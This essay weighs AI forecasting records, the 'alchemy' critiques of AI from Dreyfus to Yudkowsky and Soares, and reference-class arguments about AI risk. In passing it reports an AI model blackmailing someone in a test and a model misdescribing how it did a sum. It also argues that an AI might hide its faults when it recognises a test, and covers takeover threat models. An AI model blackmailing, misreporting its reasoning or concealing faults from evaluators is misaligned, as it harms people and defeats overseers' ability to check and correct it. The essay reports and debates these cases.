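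FrontierMath, a much harder collection of original problems, is a more extreme example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest problems, expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems' scores were now too high for it to distinguish between them.

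The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after it found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early systems may therefore have lost marks for right answers. If 42 per cent of the original 50 problems were faulty, 29 were sound. The best system in July 2025 scored 5 per cent, which means two or three correct answers. Even if all of those were on sound problems, it solved only about one sound problem in ten. Better AI therefore explains most of the rise.

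Test conditions can matter much more than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in March 2026 that people could solve every game and that the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what information stays available to the model. Only the lower score can be fairly compared with those of other companies' systems. But even 62.7 per cent is a startling improvement on 0.5 per cent in less than six months.

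These examples are limited evidence because anyone can pick ones that suit their case. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a good forecasting record, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is stronger evidence than the FrontierMath story because the panel had committed to its forecasts beforehand. But the finding applies to benchmarks, and a panel that is too cautious about test scores could still be right, or too hopeful, about jobs.

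An older set of forecasts erred in both directions. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would reach a list of milestones. Levermore (2023) checked the list and found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, but slower in playing games and in robotics. He thought they had been fairly good at guessing which areas would advance fastest.

### Recent optimism that ran ahead of events

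*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI systems outperform the best human programmers in early 2027. In 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They found that most of the general descriptions had held up, but that the progress they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, an event the story places two years after publication would happen after about three years, in the spring of 2028. That error is much smaller than Simon's, at least so far. Few forecasters grade their own work in public, although Lifland and Kokotajlo did choose what to measure and how to weigh it.

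One of the group's forecasters also moved his own date for AGI four years later over seven months. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives his median, the year by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He changed it partly because the team had corrected its mathematical model. A date that moves this much is a poor basis for a plan, but changing it was more honest than defending the old one.

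Public forecasts on the website Metaculus have moved later as well. In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in about 2026. By July 2026 they expected it in August 2028. Some of the delay may reflect the question's wording, which relies on an odd collection of tests, including an old Atari game and a conversation contest that no longer takes place. Before GPT-4, the forecast had moved a long way in the opposite direction, from around 2040 at the start of 2022.

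Promises about money have run further ahead of events. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey of companies, found that 40 per cent of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Only 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, the same as the year before. AI improved greatly over those twelve months, so a lack of capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Companies have to reorganise work before a new tool saves them money, and competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers. The survey also relies on what managers say, and many of them may not know how AI has affected earnings.

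### Does one kind of error predominate?

People have been wrong about AI in both directions, and neither promoters nor doubters have a clearly better record. The field's founders predicted human-level AI decades too early. Forecasters in the 2020s repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, while some of the boldest of them expected the consequences too soon. People may tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate the pace of everything that depends on companies, customers and regulators. The cases here fit that idea, but they can't establish it because they are few and were obviously chosen for being memorable.

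To show that one error is more common, a researcher would have to gather forecasts by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every forecast in certain journals over certain years. Each forecast would need a date and a test that both sides accept. The researcher would have to count questions about benchmarks, human-level AI and profits separately. Most of the questions should also be settled by now, or the count will miss forecasts that are too pessimistic, as the MIRI collection does.

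If errors in the two directions were equally likely, at least fifteen of the twenty forecasts would err in the same direction only about 4 per cent of the time, so such a result would be decent evidence of a bias. But this holds only if the forecasts are independent. Five books by Kurzweil are closer to one forecast than to five, and researchers who all read the same exciting paper will make the same mistake.

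Forecasts that come with probabilities need a different test. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI is bound to transform society from those who think it is likely to. Anyone in the first group who gave a date is proved wrong if the transformation hasn't happened by then. But someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of ten events should expect about three of them not to happen, and we can call that person too optimistic only if clearly more than three don't.

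## What do people mean when they call AI alchemy?

People mean different things when they call AI alchemy. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus meant roughly that it would fail. In 2017, Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher at Google, used the word for methods that work for reasons nobody can explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI used it in 2025 to argue that such methods could kill everyone. The political scientist Henry Farrell compares AI's prophets to the magicians who lived off Renaissance princes, which is an argument about people rather than machines. These arguments don't support one another. If Dreyfus were right that AI will stall, Yudkowsky and Soares would have little to fear.

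### Dreyfus's argument that AI will fail

Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 studying the philosophical problems of thinking machines at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described how researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition alike had a striking early success, made confident predictions and then got stuck. One of them wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but in 1963 they weren't. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. A well-known chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

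Dreyfus's argument was roughly this:

1. Programs did well at simple tasks and then stopped improving at harder ones.
2. The harder tasks need abilities that people have and digital computers, which work in separate, unambiguous steps, lack.
3. So more work of the same kind will not produce human intelligence.

He named three such abilities. People can take in a whole chessboard without examining each piece, tell what is essential to a problem from what isn't, and tolerate ambiguity. A chess player, for example, decides what counts as "danger" only as precisely as the position requires, whereas a program needs a definition.

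Dreyfus wrote that alchemists were so successful in getting mercury out of what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He was replying partly to two AI researchers who had written that no argument or theorem showed an insurmountable obstacle to human intelligence in machines. He imagined a fifteenth-century alchemist saying the same about the philosopher's stone.

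This is a better argument than the usual one from alchemy, because premise 2 gives a reason for the failure that doesn't depend on how much anyone promised. Dreyfus also pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they gave up alchemy and reached the level of chemistry or the deeper level of the nucleus. He thought that intelligent machines might likewise be possible but would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

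### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that AI has some limit, that research had stalled, and that the limit was close. The first claim is true but useless unless someone says where the limit is. Papert denied that research had stalled. He wrote that the pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes while their successors worked on narrow technical problems, and that an outsider could easily mistake this for stagnation.

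The third claim was the one that mattered, and Papert thought Dreyfus had reached it by taking the failure of one method as the failure of all methods. Dreyfus had put checkers, which computers played well, in a different class from chess, which they played badly. Papert replied that the difference was one of quantity. A checkers player has about 7 legal moves in a typical position and a chess player about 30, so the number of sequences to examine six moves ahead is

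7<sup>6</sup> = 117,649 for checkers, and 30<sup>6</sup> = 729,000,000 for chess

Chess is about 6,000 times harder by this measure, but a faster computer or a better way of discarding bad moves can make up that difference. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus never considered how much larger computers might become.

In some of his examples, Dreyfus also demanded more of computers than of people. He argued that a machine betting on horses can't consider everything that might matter, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, but a human gambler can't either. Dreyfus had compared AI researchers to alchemists, and Papert went on to compare anyone who tried to settle the limits of chess programs by philosophy to circle-squarers and inventors of perpetual motion.

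In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under a quotation from Dreyfus, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones would do.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked what Dreyfus had said about chess. *Newsweek* later claimed he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, but he had only reported that a ten-year-old beat a computer in one game in 1960. He had also written that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess. But his report listed chess in a table under "uncomputable games", and it said that computers were near the limit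 of what they could do and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". His defenders are right about what he wrote, but Papert was right that a reader of the report would not have expected a chess program as good as MacHack two years later.

### Does Dreyfus's objection reach today's systems?

Dreyfus considered several ways for a computer to play chess. It could examine every possible game, which would take far too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as computers do for the matchstick game nim, but nobody knows one for chess. Or it could follow rules of thumb that experts had written down. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts know when to break the rules and can't say how they know.

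Martin and Williams say he overlooked another method that Deep Blue used when it beat Kasparov in 1997. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked in them, so its programmers could use the results of the players' judgement without needing the players to explain it. Martin and Williams see language models such as ChatGPT as a larger version of the same idea, with human writing in place of chess games. They probably overstate how much the stored games mattered, since Deep Blue also examined some 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that grandmasters had helped refine. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without human games or experts' rules of thumb.

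Dreyfus's report listed translation between natural languages and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns as activities that no kind of program could perform. Ordinary digital computers now do both well. He was right that explicit rules would not be enough for either, but wrong to attribute the limit to the digital computer itself. A neural network runs on the same type of machine but at a different level of description, rather like the move from alchemy to a deeper level at the end of his story. People who quote him against language models usually leave out that ending. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, which takes Papert's side, describes their rediscovery of Dreyfus as having the tone of a conspiracy theory.

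Some philosophers have tried to extend the objection to neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother gave such networks a better chance than symbolic programs, but thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had something like our bodies and needs. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning escapes the objection about rules. Language models have an "attention mechanism" that calculates how much each word in a text matters to the others, so nobody has to supply endless rules about context. The paper's remaining objection is that a model calculates what is relevant without caring about it.

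This may be true, but it is no reason to expect AI to fail. A system that cares about nothing can still translate a contract or write a computer virus. Papert warned in 1968 that people slip from asking whether a machine could do a secretary's job to asking whether it would have an inner life like the secretary's.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) makes the easier-to-test claim that language models produce false statements because their structure imitates the relations between words without any experience of the world. If this were the only cause, better training and access to reference works should make little difference. Yet both reduce false statements, though not to zero, and the models still have no experience of the world. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid reviewed Dreyfus's objections and concluded that they remain relevant,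 partly because they are so open to interpretation. This is a reason to reread Dreyfus, but not to rely on him for forecasts.

### Rahimi and LeCun on methods without theory

Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy at NIPS, the field's main conference, while accepting an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. He said that machine learning, like alchemy, had become a collection of tricks that work well but that researchers barely understand. Unlike Dreyfus, he granted that the methods work and objected to how people were about to use them. Synced (2017) quotes him as saying that AI systems already govern health care and influence public debate, and that he would rather society relied on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". In areas like these, he argued, nobody should depend on a method that nobody can explain, so AI needs better foundations before people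 use it there.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a neural network and usually makes it learn faster. Its inventors said in 2015 that it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer from drifting while the earlier layers learned. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT deliberately made the inputs drift, and their networks still learned about as well. Engineers had been using a method that worked, with an explanation that was probably wrong. Medieval metalworkers similarly made good brass while believing that the copper was partway to becoming gold.

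Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers almost always build things before theorists can explain them. They had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought too much respect for theory had done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would work, though it often did. He compared abandoning them to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

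LeCun's examples are good evidence that engineers can make progress without a theory, but they don't show that everyone else is safe in the meantime. James Watt improved the steam engine in the 1760s and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824, but boilers kept bursting and killing people for most of the nineteenth century. Thermodynamics alone didn't stop the explosions. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested popular explanations for them by experiment and rejected several. Inspection and stronger boilers later did much to reduce the explosions.

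Rahimi wanted something closer to those boiler tests than to thermodynamics. *Response to Yann LeCun* greatly narrowed the disagreement between the two men. In it, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important because they solve immediate problems and speed everyone up. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let a newcomer learn what the best engineers knew by instinct, not mathematics for its own sake.

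VentureBeat reported a harder objection to LeCun from the philosopher Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who argued that older engineers built on natural science they already understood. The theory behind a dam holds whatever its size, he said, whereas large language models have outgrown our ability to investigate them. He is too generous to older engineering. The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940 because designers had made bridges longer and lighter without understanding how wind would affect them. But that example supports his worry about size.

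A different comparison comes from *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a cryptography teacher who tells students that code-making before modern theory was like alchemy. People called one famous cipher unbreakable for about three hundred years, until a Prussian officer published a way to break it in 1863. Three centuries without a known failure would be excellent evidence that a bridge is safe, but it was poor evidence for the cipher because an intelligent opponent was looking for the one weakness that everybody had missed. Whether we can trust AI on its record alone therefore depends on what it has to withstand. A good record is stronger evidence for a system that sorts photographs, which at worst has to handle unusual ones, than for a system that guards a bank's computers against people trying to deceive it.

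Researchers understand the inner workings of AI systems better than they did in 2017. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimates the size of the answer, another determines that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one. The tracing explains how the model does the sum, and it shows that the model's own account can't be trusted. But the team said its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

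Companies can also predict some results of training very accurately. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's average error in predicting text from trial models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. No alchemist could make comparable predictions. But companies can tell little from average error about which abilities or faults a new model will have. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that such ignorance about one's own product is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". LeCun's example of steam engines suggests he was exaggerating a little, but Amodei's company sells these systems and had no obvious reason to make them sound mysterious to customers.

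### Yudkowsky and Soares on why ignorance is dangerous

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call one chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Their wider argument has these steps:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training them, and can't choose or check the aims that result.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, so nobody would get a second attempt.
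3. People don't solve a problem this hard at the first attempt without a mature science.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

The comparison with alchemy is meant to show that a mature science of AI doesn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss prominent people's plans for making superintelligence safe, such as Elon Musk's idea that an AI devoted to truth would preserve humanity because we are interesting. They think these plans are the hopeful general theories of a field that doesn't yet know what can go wrong. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can list the ways a reactor can fail.

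This is a fair description of Musk's plan, but the comparison with alchemy does not support premise 2. Alchemists were ignorant but mostly harmless, because no mistake about mercury and sulphur could destroy a city. The danger in the argument comes entirely from the power of a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish separately. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 would be a closer analogy, because physicists with a very good theory still badly misjudged the size of the explosion.

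Two months after the book appeared, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) sharply criticized it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* for relying on parables where it needs evidence. In the chapter on why AI would have alien aims, they count about 800 words of conversation between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company and its AI, but find almost no research on real systems. An online appendix lists real incidents, including an AI model that blackmailed someone in a test and another that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human faults, which suggest human drives more than alien ones.

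A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it hardly matters whether an AI's aims are alien, because a human being with the powers of a superintelligence could also be a disaster. This seems right. It matters much more whether AI systems will have harmful aims at all, and how strongly they will pursue them.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the friendly behaviour of today's chatbots reveals little about the chatbots' aims, because companies trained them repeatedly until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a colleague who brings biscuits to the office but might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument here, because nobody trained the colleague to bring biscuits, and we have long experience of what people who share food are usually like. But weak evidence of good aims isn't evidence of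 bad ones, so Yudkowsky and Soares still need a reason to think that nearly all the aims training could produce would be fatal.

People who call AI alchemy compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, yet people came to enjoy ice cream and, later, to use contraception. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could adjust only our genes, which contain very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like the way children absorb the values of their culture. The difference between evolution and training weakens the argument from evolution a good deal. But the comparison with children is also imperfect, because children start with human brains and feelings, which neural networks lack.

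The other main dispute is about second attempts. Barnett and colleagues point out that engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe gradually, by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, and that OpenAI has made its models far more obedient in the same way. They expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate stages, and give Microsoft as an example of something too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI may improve gradually, but argue that fixes which work on an AI too weak to resist may not work on one strong enough to resist.

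Gradual progress helps only if weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones, early enough for someone to act. An AI that could recognise a test might hide its faults during it, which a plane with a cracked wing can't do. So the essay's observation that AI systems were rarely, if ever, caught plotting against people in 2025 is reassuring mainly about the systems of 2025. Another reader on the forum defended purely logical arguments for expecting dangers that will appear only in more capable AI. Such arguments can justify looking for a danger and preparing for it, but the near certainty in the book's title also requires evidence that their assumptions hold for real systems. Research that looks inside models is one of the few ways to get that evidence.

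### The magi and their princes

In a review of *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book by the science writer Adam Becker, Farrell argues that today's ideas about AI are much older than the technology. Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky described a future of immortality, endless resources or sudden extinction years before chatbots, drawing partly on science fiction. Becker calls their outlook an "ideology of technological salvation". Farrell compares its leading figures with the magi at the court of Rudolf II, who also promised everything and had influence with rulers.

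Many readers will conclude that we should disbelieve these people. The implied premises are that they got their beliefs from fiction and wishful thinking, and that they gain money and influence by spreading them.

Sociologists have studied how promises of this kind attract money. Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) describes how funders who accept a promise put it on their agenda and give researchers money and time. The researchers then have to deliver what someone had only hoped for, so the promise becomes a requirement. A 2006 review of this research by Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, argued that expectations help to produce the future they describe because they coordinate people who would otherwise hesitate. The usual example is Moore's law, the 1965 forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chip makers planned their products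 around it because each assumed that its rivals would keep up, and this helped it come true.

OpenAI's history fits the pattern quite well. As Farrell tells it, people who believed that superhuman AI was coming persuaded wealthy backers to fund a non-profit laboratory that would make it safe. When the laboratory found that larger models worked better, keeping the promise required far more money than donors would give, so it turned to commercial investors, who expected products.

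A promise can also attract money when it is phrased as a warning. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims but presents them as frightening. One of his targets was the criticism of social media companies. Many critics assumed that these companies could control people's behaviour, as the companies were telling advertisers, and few asked whether it was true. In what looks like a similar case, Jake Sullivan, who was about to step down as American national security adviser, warned about what would happen if China controlled the "potentially god-like powers" of AI.

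But criti-hype is a fault only when the critic hasn't checked the claim. Frederick Soddy believed both the promises and the warnings about atomic energy, and he was right to believe the warnings. The term also doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, because he was writing about superintelligence before OpenAI existed. If Farrell's history is right, the promoters took many of their ideas from Yudkowsky.

### When does the origin of a belief count against it?

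Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Leo Szilard had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells before he worked out how a chain reaction might produce one. Science fiction was one source of his fear, but anyone who dismissed the fear for that reason would have been wrong about the bomb. Similarly, we can't tell from Vinge's novels whether superintelligence is possible.

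Origins do matter when the claim itself is our only evidence. If you learn the time from a clock and then discover that the clock has stopped, you no longer have a reason to believe what it showed, although it may happen to be right. Someone who would make the same claim whether or not it was true is like the stopped clock. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, puts this exactly:

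odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company will build AGI within five years. Its chief executive then announces that it will. If he would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 80 per cent of the time when it was false, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.125, and your estimate rises to about 22 per cent. If he would say it equally often in both cases, your estimate stays at 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a speaker's interest in a claim usually makes his statement weak evidence for it without making the claim less likely. His statement would make the claim less likely only if he were more likely to say it when it was false than when it was true.

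Farrell's comparison is a good reason not to take AI leaders at their word, especially when nobody else can check their claims. Farrell notes that AI companies hold nearly all the data on what the most advanced systems can do, and cites a finding that Google DeepMind's papers alone get more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. Keely had a similar advantage because he chose the room and the machine for every demonstration of his motor. But outsiders can now check many claims about AI. For example, a mathematician can check a proof by an AI system without knowing who built or funded the system.

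The same test applies to sceptics. Dreyfus wrote that intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists and existentialists", whose philosophy he defended, and Papert used the remark against him. Papert had an interest too, since he was defending his own field. We can judge whether computers could play chess from MacHack's games, but not from either man's interest. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate most work, and they would lose out if governments acted on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that doesn't weaken their point about genes and neural networks.

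LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He now has a financial reason to say so, because he is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a new company working on an alternative (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). But he was already saying it while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. His opinion stayed the same when his financial interests changed, which suggests that money doesn't explain it, though he could still be wrong.

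Farrell concedes that the visions he distrusts may have done some good. He recalls Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Perhaps, he writes, dreams of eternal life similarly persuaded people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative, though he adds "Perhaps not". The sociology of expectations makes his suggestion plausible. Rudolf's alchemists also had a dream and a rich patron, but they failed because no furnace can turn lead into gold. The money spent on AI paid for experiments that could succeed, and some did.

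## Does a long list of failed promises make AI's power or danger unlikely?

You don't need to know how AI works to argue from the record of earlier promises. The argument has four steps:

1. Most promises of limitless power, wealth or knowledge failed.
2. AI's promise is one of them.
3. So AI's promise will probably fail.
4. So the danger from AI is small.

This argument is stronger than a simple comparison with alchemy because it doesn't depend on why the earlier promises failed. Similarly, insurers charge young drivers more without knowing why any particular one will crash.

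### A list of panics

James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a similar argument from failed warnings rather than failed promises. His *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, calls fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics". In 1964 the *New Republic* predicted an age of famine, but widespread obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not support four billion people, and it now has eight billion. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed seven million in three years.

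Lewis's argument doesn't depend on step 3. In a second article, CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, he expects AI to be powerful enough to reshape economies. He still thinks the danger is small.

His list is weaker than it looks. Governments reported roughly seven million Covid deaths, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused almost 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit came much closer than Lewis allows. People may have prevented other predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and governments later phased those gases out. The worst damage never happened, but that doesn't mean the chemists had panicked.

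Lewis makes one exception, for nuclear weapons. He writes that they are the only technology built so far that could cause an existential catastrophe, and he thinks people learned from them to expect doom from other technologies. But anyone who had drawn up such a list in 1938 would have found no exceptions, and would have been wrong about the next case, nuclear weapons.

In the second article, Lewis calls the predictions of nuclear doom "statistically wrong". The statistics don't show that. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The chance of getting through 77 years without one would be

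0.99<sup>77</sup> ≈ 0.46

So we would have escaped nearly half the time, even at a risk most people would find intolerable. Counting failed predictions is even less useful for human extinction, because nobody would survive to count one that came true.

### Which list does AI belong on?

Step 2 is true but incomplete. Some of AI's promoters do promise almost limitless power, but AI also belongs on other lists, which can lead to different conclusions. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

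| Reference class | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of limitless power, such as perpetual motion | It will probably fail | Some members broke laws of nature, and nobody has shown that AI does |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | It will transform the economy, with mixed effects | A technology joins the class only after it succeeds |
| Arrivals of a more capable species, such as modern humans | Less capable species may die out | Few cases, all of them products of evolution |

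The first two classes are poor guides to how often promises succeed, because people tend to sort the cases by how they turned out. General-purpose technologies are successes by definition, and a list of famous delusions includes only failures. Nobody has compiled a fair class, which would include every technology that once looked as promising as AI does now, whether or not it succeeded.

The third class is mainly about danger. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, though researchers disagree about how much modern humans caused this. Anyone who puts AI in this class assumes that AI systems would compete with us for what we need, as another species might, but that is one of the main points in dispute.

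### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI began a long argument about this problem in 2008. MIRI published much of it as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it outpaces everyone else.

Both men start from a distinction psychologists draw between two ways of forecasting. Someone taking the inside view predicts the outcome from the details of the case, while someone taking the outside view ignores most of those details and asks how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky describes the evidence for the outside view in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who made no such plans expected to finish four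 days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with previous essays.

Hanson was already applying this to technology in 2005, when he asked in a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might come about instead of looking at how long similar ones took. This resembles the argument that AI will disappoint. But in June 2008 he took an outside view of the whole history of growth and reached a surprising conclusion. These are the figures Yudkowsky reports, with the increase in speed calculated from them.

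| Period of growth | Began | Time to double | Faster than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | About 270 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | About 57 times, at today's rate |

If another such change came, these ratios would cut today's doubling time of fifteen years to between three and fourteen weeks. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's own estimate as one to two weeks. An outside view can therefore predict far more dramatic change than most inside views do. This one is also fragile, because Hanson had only three earlier transitions to work from, and because the quantity being measured changes from brain size to population and then to the economy.

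Yudkowsky replied that month that two things can look alike without behaving alike, and that it is better to ask how a thing works inside. In the 2010 essay he explained why past cases are a better guide when the subject is homework. A student who planned to finish three assignments nine or ten days early, but handed them in only one or two days early, will probably do much the same with the fourth. Each assignment is like another ball from a barrel we have already drawn from many times, but farming and a self-improving AI are too different to count as draws from the same barrel.

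Yudkowsky also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class of cases with one of its own. A LessWrong user had grouped belief in a coming "singularity" with other beliefs in the arrival of a new world, and said that such beliefs had never once come true. Yudkowsky could reply with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, where anyone who predicted more of the same would have looked "pathetically overconservative". Rather than trade examples, he preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions, a method he had defended in *The Weak Inside View* (2008).

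Hanson thought the contrast between surface and depth was mistaken. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he pointed out that comparing a hammer with a mask by texture and colour is superficial if you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry around, but right if you want to hang it on a wall. Every comparison leaves out some details, and the purpose determines which ones matter. He thought that studies of innovation and economic growth leave out the right details for predicting the arrival of machine minds. When Yudkowsky accused him of using the outside view to end discussion, Hanson answered that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He also asked how accurate people's past predictions from ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been.

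Hanson is right about the hammer, but the same standard applies to his own figures. He needs a reason to think the change from hunting to farming is evidence about software, and three transitions don't provide much of one. Yudkowsky is right that the experiments on shopping and homework don't give a forecast about AI any special authority.

But Yudkowsky's own record shows why Hanson was wary of the alternative. In 2008, Yudkowsky's main example of a bad analogy was the hope that a neural network would think because the brain is a network of neurons. He ridiculed this hope by comparing it to building a computer in the shape of a person and expecting it to walk. He was right that the resemblance proved nothing, but the approach worked, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

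According to AI Impacts, Hanson later thought that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The first claim is much harder to believe after the benchmark results of the past two years. The second could still be true, and it doesn't contradict his 2008 forecast, which was about how fast growth would be after the next transition.

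### Kokotajlo's advice to drop the phrase

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good. He listed things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both this list and his list of things people call an "inside view".

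The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved one. The experiments support reference-class forecasting, and he worried that people were using the term to make untested methods seem equally credible. He described an analogy as being like a reference class with lower standards, since the cases can be few and the similarities weaker. He didn't object to analogies as long as people called them that.

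A later reviewer on the same forum objected that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer thought it was enough to ask people what they mean. Another reader found the two terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. The milder advice is enough for judging an argument if people follow it.

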